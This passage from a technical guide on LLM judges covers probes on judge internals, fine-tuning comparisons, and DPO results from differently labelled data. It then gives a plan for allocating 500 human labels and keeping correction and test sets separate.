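The largest gain is on LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the more attractive answer is the worse one. A larger probe that read more of the judge's internal state reached 84.6 per cent there. Part of that score comes from learning that shorter answers win on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the larger probe scored 68.6 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent for a control with shuffled labels. The judges' internal states therefore contained useful information that their verdicts missed, but less than the 84.6 per cent score alone would indicate.

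On Chatbot Arena, JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the probe didn't really improve on asking the judge in both orders. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest first checking how well length alone predicts the human labels, and trying a probe if the accuracy is about 75 per cent or more. That threshold comes from only eight benchmarks. Ordinary preference data probably looks more like HH-RLHF than LLMBar, so most teams won't need a probe.

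Fine-tuning judges on a small set of human labels improved accuracy more than training a probe on them. Four judges averaged 55.0 per cent across three benchmarks with their plain verdicts. Using 256 human labels raised the average to 63.4 per cent with a probe and 72.4 per cent with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. On safety pairs, the probe lowered accuracy from 66.7 to 59.2 per cent, while LoRA raised it to 75.3 per cent.

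The probe beat full fine-tuning in one test. A 24-billion-parameter judge scored 70.0 per cent before fine-tuning. With 3,349 labels, it scored 75.3 per cent with a probe and 65.9 per cent after full fine-tuning. The researchers had not tuned the training settings and don't claim that probes beat well-tuned training in general.

They also tested whether training on the probe's labels produces a better policy. They labelled the same pairs in three ways, using the judge's verdicts, the probe's predictions and the original human ("gold") labels. They then ran DPO on each labelled set and measured each policy's accuracy on held-out human-labelled pairs.

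| Benchmark, judge and policy | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B judge, 1.5B policy | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B judge, 3B policy | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B judge, 1.5B policy | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 9B judge, 1.5B policy | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B judge, 3B policy | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

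The probe's labels recovered most of the gap on LLMBar and a smaller part on RewardBench 2, where a repeat of the last setting showed no gain. But length predicts the right choice on both benchmarks, so a policy could score well mostly by learning to favour answers of a certain length. Nobody compared the policies' written answers. The trial shows that better labels can improve a DPO-trained policy's scores, but it provides little evidence about ordinary chat data.

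A probe also needs labels from the task where the team will use it. One trained on LLMBar lost 29 points on RewardBench 2. When a probe works, its confidence can help choose pairs for people to check. The probe's confidence predicted which verdicts were wrong much better than the judge's own confidence on LLMBar, but slightly worse on HH-RLHF.

### Dividing 500 human labels

Suppose the team can afford 500 human labels in total, about 25 hours of work, and the judge will label 10,000 pairs. A reasonable division is:

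| Purpose | Labels | Which pairs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the judge | 100 | Random pairs of the starting policy's answers | Before the judge labels the data |
| Correcting the judge | 100 | Pairs where the judge is probably wrong | Before training the policy |
| Final test | 300 | Trained policy against starting model, on random prompts | After training |

The first 100 labels are enough to rule out a bad judge, though not to separate two good ones.

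For the second 100, the team trains a small reward model on the judge's 10,000 labels and has people check pairs with low margins. Suppose the judge is wrong on a quarter of all pairs but on half of the checked ones. People would find about 50 mistakes, and fixing only those would lower the overall error rate from 25 to 24.5 per cent.

Reading the 50 mistakes to find a common cause is more useful. Perhaps the judge keeps choosing answers that sound confident but skip part of the question. The team can add a rule against this to the prompt and have the judge relabel all 10,000 pairs in both orders, for about $200 at a cent per call. If the rule fixes 500 of the 2,500 mistakes, the error rate falls to 20 per cent. Finding 500 mistakes by hand would take about 1,000 labels, even if the judge kept being wrong on half the checked pairs.

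The new rule could also make other verdicts worse. The team can check this on the first 100 pairs, since comparing two prompts is still part of choosing a judge. If the new prompt agrees with people on clearly fewer pairs than the old prompt does, the team should drop the rule. About 20 of the 100 correction labels should come from high-margin pairs, because a repeated bias there would otherwise go unnoticed.

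The last 300 labels are for the final test described earlier, in which the policy needs a win rate of about 55.7 per cent to show a clear improvement. Moving 200 of them to correction would raise that figure to nearly 60 per cent, so the team could easily miss a real gain. If the first 100 labels show that the judge already agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, the team can use most of the correction labels for the test instead.

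#### Keeping the sets apart

Including the correction pairs when measuring the judge's agreement with people would give a misleading rate. Suppose the true rate is 75 per cent and the team pools its 100 random pairs with the 100 doubtful pairs it labelled for correction. If the judge matches people on 75 of the random pairs and 50 of the doubtful ones, its measured agreement is 62.5 per cent. If the team then puts the correction pairs into the prompt as examples, the judge might match 95 of them, which would raise the measured rate to 85 per cent. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the judge will agree with people on new pairs.

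The final test needs new human labels, because the trained policy's answers don't exist when people make the earlier ones, but it could accidentally reuse the earlier prompts. The policy would then be tested on requests it had already trained on, some with labels that people had corrected, and would probably do better than on new ones. To prevent this, the team should divide the prompts into three groups before any labeling starts and keep reworded versions of the same request in the same group. Whoever writes the judge's rules also shouldn't read the test prompts.

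A team that already has 300 comparisons can take the first two sets from them if the compared answers are similar to the policy's own. It should still reserve the annotators' time for the 300 test labels before it starts.
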